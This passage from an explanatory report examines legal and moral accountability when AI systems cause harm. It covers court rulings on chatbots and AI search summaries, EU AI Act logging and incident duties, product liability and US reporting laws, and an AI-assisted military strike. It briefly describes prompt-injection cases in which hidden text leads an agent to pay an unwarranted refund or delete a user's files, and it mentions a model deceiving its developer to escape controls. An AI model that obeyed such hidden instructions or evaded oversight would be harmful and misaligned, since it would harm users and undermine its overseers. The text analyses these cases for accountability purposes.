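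Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. It also argued that the answer was not Aesthetify's own commercial act, because nobody could determine whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had caused the answer. An outside firm had built the chatbot, and Aesthetify said the material supplied to it contained no false claims about the doctors' qualifications.

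The court accepted that outsiders could not trace how the chatbot reached an answer, but held that this "black box problem" did not matter. Aesthetify had decided to put the chatbot on its website and could influence what it told customers. The best evidence of that influence was that the company stopped the false answers after the complaint. It added an instruction to answer neutrally when asked about specialist titles, and a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist". Under the statute in question, the company was also responsible for its outside contractor's work.

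Aesthetify also claimed that it could not have foreseen the chatbot's answer. The court replied that the law did not require foreseeability, and that the company would have lost even if it had. People considering cosmetic surgery obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so a careful company would have expected the question and tested the chatbot on it.

This resembles the audit of the refund tool, since the court considered what the company controlled, what it could have anticipated and how easily it could have prevented the problem. But the court did not decide whether a company would also be liable for answers that a user provokes with a loaded question. That matters for the refund case, because a message with hidden instructions is a far stronger provocation.

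DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the Hamm judgment with *Moffatt* and suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability for what chatbots tell customers on a company's own website. It says the court held the doctors responsible, but the order is against their company. The case concerned an injunction and €260 in costs, not damages for an injured patient. The court gave permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the judgment was not final in June 2026.

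Two weeks after the Hamm ruling, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, that falsely linked a publishing house to subscription scams. The trade news site PPC Land reports that none of the links next to the summaries supported the connection, and the first source they cited did not mention the publishing house. The decisive evidence was again the output and its sources. The court concluded that the claims originated in the summaries and that Google could have checked them against the cited pages.

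Google also argued that a later revision of the system had removed the false text. But the court found that a recurrence could not be reliably ruled out with the algorithms in use, so the injunction was still necessary. The same reasoning would count against a company that reran its agent a few times after an incident and offered the clean results as proof that the problem was gone. ASIS International quotes Google as saying it is reviewing the decision, and reports that Google will appeal.

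Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, slightly overstates the convergence between these cases and decisions in Hamburg and Frankfurt. The Frankfurt court accepted only in principle that Google could be liable, and dismissed the claim because the disputed summary turned out not to be false.

A court in China reached the opposite result on somewhat similar facts. In June 2025, an AI app gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted that it was right, promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong and invited the user to sue. The user sued and lost. According to Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the provider and that a claimant has to show fault, not just an error, for a provider to be liable. The lawyers Song and Wang explain that the provider had taken reasonable care by using common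 industry methods to improve accuracy and warning users about mistakes.

The Hangzhou court did not need to know why the model invented the address. Under a fault standard, the relevant evidence is the warnings, tests and safeguards, which investigators can still examine after the original computation is lost.

### Logs and serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Courts can decide such cases only if someone has kept evidence. The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. A customer service agent that pays refunds is probably not high-risk under the Act, though a similar agent that screened job applicants probably would be.

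Four articles matter most to an investigator:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its life, including those that help to identify risks and monitor its operation.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.
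- Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened.

Article 12 lists specific log fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. For other high-risk systems, a log could arguably comply without storing the full context or the arguments of every tool call, so the law does not guarantee that investigators will have the record they need.

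The six-month minimum is still useful. Anthropic took 72 days to discover Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and might never have discovered it if it had deleted its test logs after 30 days.

Under Article 73, a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Reasonable likelihood is a sensible threshold for systems whose behaviour nobody can reproduce exactly, because investigators can establish it from reruns well before they can prove the cause.

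The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Developers naturally react to a bad incident by changing the prompt straight away, as Aesthetify did. Under Article 73, a provider would be wise to stop the system, save an exact copy and notify the authority before experimenting.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them that July, mainly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. The EU did not postpone the rule that chatbots must disclose that they are AI. It has applied since August 2, 2026,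 so it probably covers the refund agent.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26. Article 73, which sets out the reporting duty, is in a later chapter, but it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed. The reporting duty will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

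Companies also need to check which role they have under the Act. A company that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider, even if another firm supplied the model. The refund company, which assembled its agent from a hosted model and its own scaffolding, would probably be both provider and deployer. If the agent were high-risk, the company could not leave the incident report to its model supplier.

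### When a claimant cannot prove the cause

The AI Act imposes duties on companies, but an injured person's right to compensation comes from the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products placed on the EU market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Products released before then stay under the rules from 1985.

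The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. Only natural persons can claim, and purely financial losses are excluded, so it would not help the refund company. Moffatt's overpayment for his tickets would not qualify either, because it was a purely financial loss.

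Suppose instead that someone buys an AI assistant for a home computer in 2027. Hidden text in an email tells the assistant to delete files, and ten years of family photos disappear. The buyer does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The starting point is still that the buyer must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

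1. If the buyer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the email and the time of the deletion, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets.
2. If the maker fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
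3. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the buyer has to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes them.

The maker can rebut each presumption, for example by producing a log showing that the buyer deleted the photos by hand. The attacker's involvement would not reduce what the maker owes the buyer if a defect also contributed to the damage.

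The fourth rule was written for systems like these. Under the directive's introductory text, a court can accept that proof is excessively difficult without the claimant having to describe the AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. The text sets no threshold for "likely", so national courts will have to decide on one. The presumptions also partly make up for unequal access to evidence, since a maker that withholds its logs risks losing the case.

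The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, much shorter than the time an injured person has to sue. That person generally has three years after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, with a limit of ten years after the product went on sale. The disclosure duty covers evidence at the maker's disposal, which may no longer include a log that the maker lawfully deleted two years earlier. But early deletion is also risky for the maker, because it may destroy the only evidence that could rebut a presumption.

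For purely financial losses, claimants still depend on contracts and national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

DLA Piper had found no American ruling similar to *Moffatt* or Hamm by June 2026. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In the refund case, a company that was sued could not simply blame the agent, but it could still point to the hidden text and the person who wrote it.

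California and New York have also passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. The table compares these laws with the EU's Article 73.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| What they report | Serious incidents, including deaths and breaches of fundamental rights | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes injury or death | A similar set of critical safety incidents |
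| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadline | 10 days for a death; 2 days for widespread incidents or disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | |
| Start | December 2027 in practice | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

California defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so its law would apply at most to the refund company's model supplier. A wrongful $900 refund would not fit the law's other categories of incident, which include the theft of model weights that leads to injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

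Claude's false murder tip probably would not have qualified either, because nobody was hurt and the tip did not endanger large numbers of people. Even if it had qualified, New York's 72-hour deadline would not have brought it to light sooner, because most of the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic knew about the tip. The deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so short ones help only if developers also search their logs.

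### When nobody seems to be responsible

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed when a learning system causes harm, a problem Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition, but a machine that learns acts on rules that nobody wrote and that even its maker may be unable to predict or read. If neither the maker nor the operator has enough control, blaming either of them is unjust, and society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

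People are often responsible for risks they knowingly create, even when they cannot predict the particular accident. A person who lets a large, badly trained dog run loose in a park is responsible if it bites someone, even though they could not have said whom it would bite. Similarly, the company knew that agents sometimes obey hidden instructions and chose to give one the power to pay out any amount. It may therefore be responsible for the refund, although nobody could have predicted that the agent would pay this customer at 14:02.

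That reply covers most foreseeable failures, but not cases where everyone took proper care and the system failed in a way no competent person would have expected. The law can still assign the cost, as the Product Liability Directive does, but there may be nobody who deserves blame. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap", since people tend to look for a culprit even when there is none.

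In the 1990s, Helen Nissenbaum worried about nearly the reverse, that too many people contribute to computer systems for anyone to stand out as responsible. This is the problem of "many hands", a term the political theorist Dennis Thompson had used about governments. Nissenbaum applied it to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, several of them fatal. Faulty software, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and inadequate responses to early reports all contributed. Nissenbaum also warned that people blame the computer to avoid answering for their own part, as Air Canada later tried to do.

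The CAST analysis of the refund case found the same difficulty, since each group at the company assumed that another was enforcing the limit.

Each person is fully responsible for their own mistake, however many others also made one. An organisation can also be at fault when none of its employees did anything very wrong, because it is responsible for arranging their work. At the refund company, management failed to assign anyone to check the old tool before an agent used it. Nissenbaum proposed, among other measures, strict liability for defective software, which compensates victims without first establishing who was at fault. The company would still need an internal investigation to find out which employee should have acted differently.

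Organisations sometimes respond to the problem of many hands by blaming the person closest to the failure. In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation.

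If the refund agent had asked for approval, a supervisor with 48 seconds per request might have clicked "approve" on a summary that left out the hidden text. The company could then have truthfully reported that a human made the final decision, but that would have explained very little about the incident.

Some human operators really are negligent, and the metaphor can excuse them too easily. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at a phone. American accident investigators concluded that the driver's distraction was the immediate cause, and that Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its drivers contributed. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver's job was to watch the road, and it was possible to do that. Investigators can tell whether an operator was negligent or had no realistic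 chance to prevent the harm by checking how much time, information and authority the person had, as they would for the supervisor.

### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the opening day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab. The US military had used Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help select targets. Who was at fault is disputed, and the public record does not establish what part the AI played.

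Much of what the public knows about the US military's inquiry comes from press reports. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline goes further than the officials did, since AI is one of the four factors they gave and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything.

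EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports Bloomberg's claim that Maven recommended the school site as a target. It also reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said AI helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

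Palantir denies that its software was to blame and says there is no evidence of any such fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026) reports that Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

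Most of these statements could be true together. Software can process outdated intelligence exactly as designed and recommend a school as a target, and a human can then approve the recommendation. Palantir could be right that its software had no fault, Petraeus could be right about the final decision, and the officials could be right that people relied on the system too much. Amodei's statement shows how little a model's maker may know about how the model is used in a classified system. If Claude was involved, the maker of the model, the maker of the targeting software and the military would each have had only part of the evidence.

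It matters legally and morally that a human made the final decision, but this does not establish that the person had a real chance to catch the mistake. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people worked in parallel, so the average cannot be used to work out how long anyone spent on the school. The military's records might show that, along with what the system recommended, how old the imagery was, whether the reviewer could see its age, and whether anyone raised a doubt.

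A trace of the targeting system would still leave out much of the chain of organizational decisions behind the incident. If staffing cuts had removed the people who normally checked for civilians, investigators would have to ask who ordered the cuts and what warnings they received, just as the refund company has to ask who gave an agent access to a tool without a limit. The officer who approved the target could be at fault, or could be taking the blame for decisions others made months earlier.

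The Pentagon has the records, so it is responsible for explaining the Iran school strike, whoever turns out to be at fault. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report about the delay and adds that an investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the results in July. Newsweek found that the Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, almost nine months after the strike.
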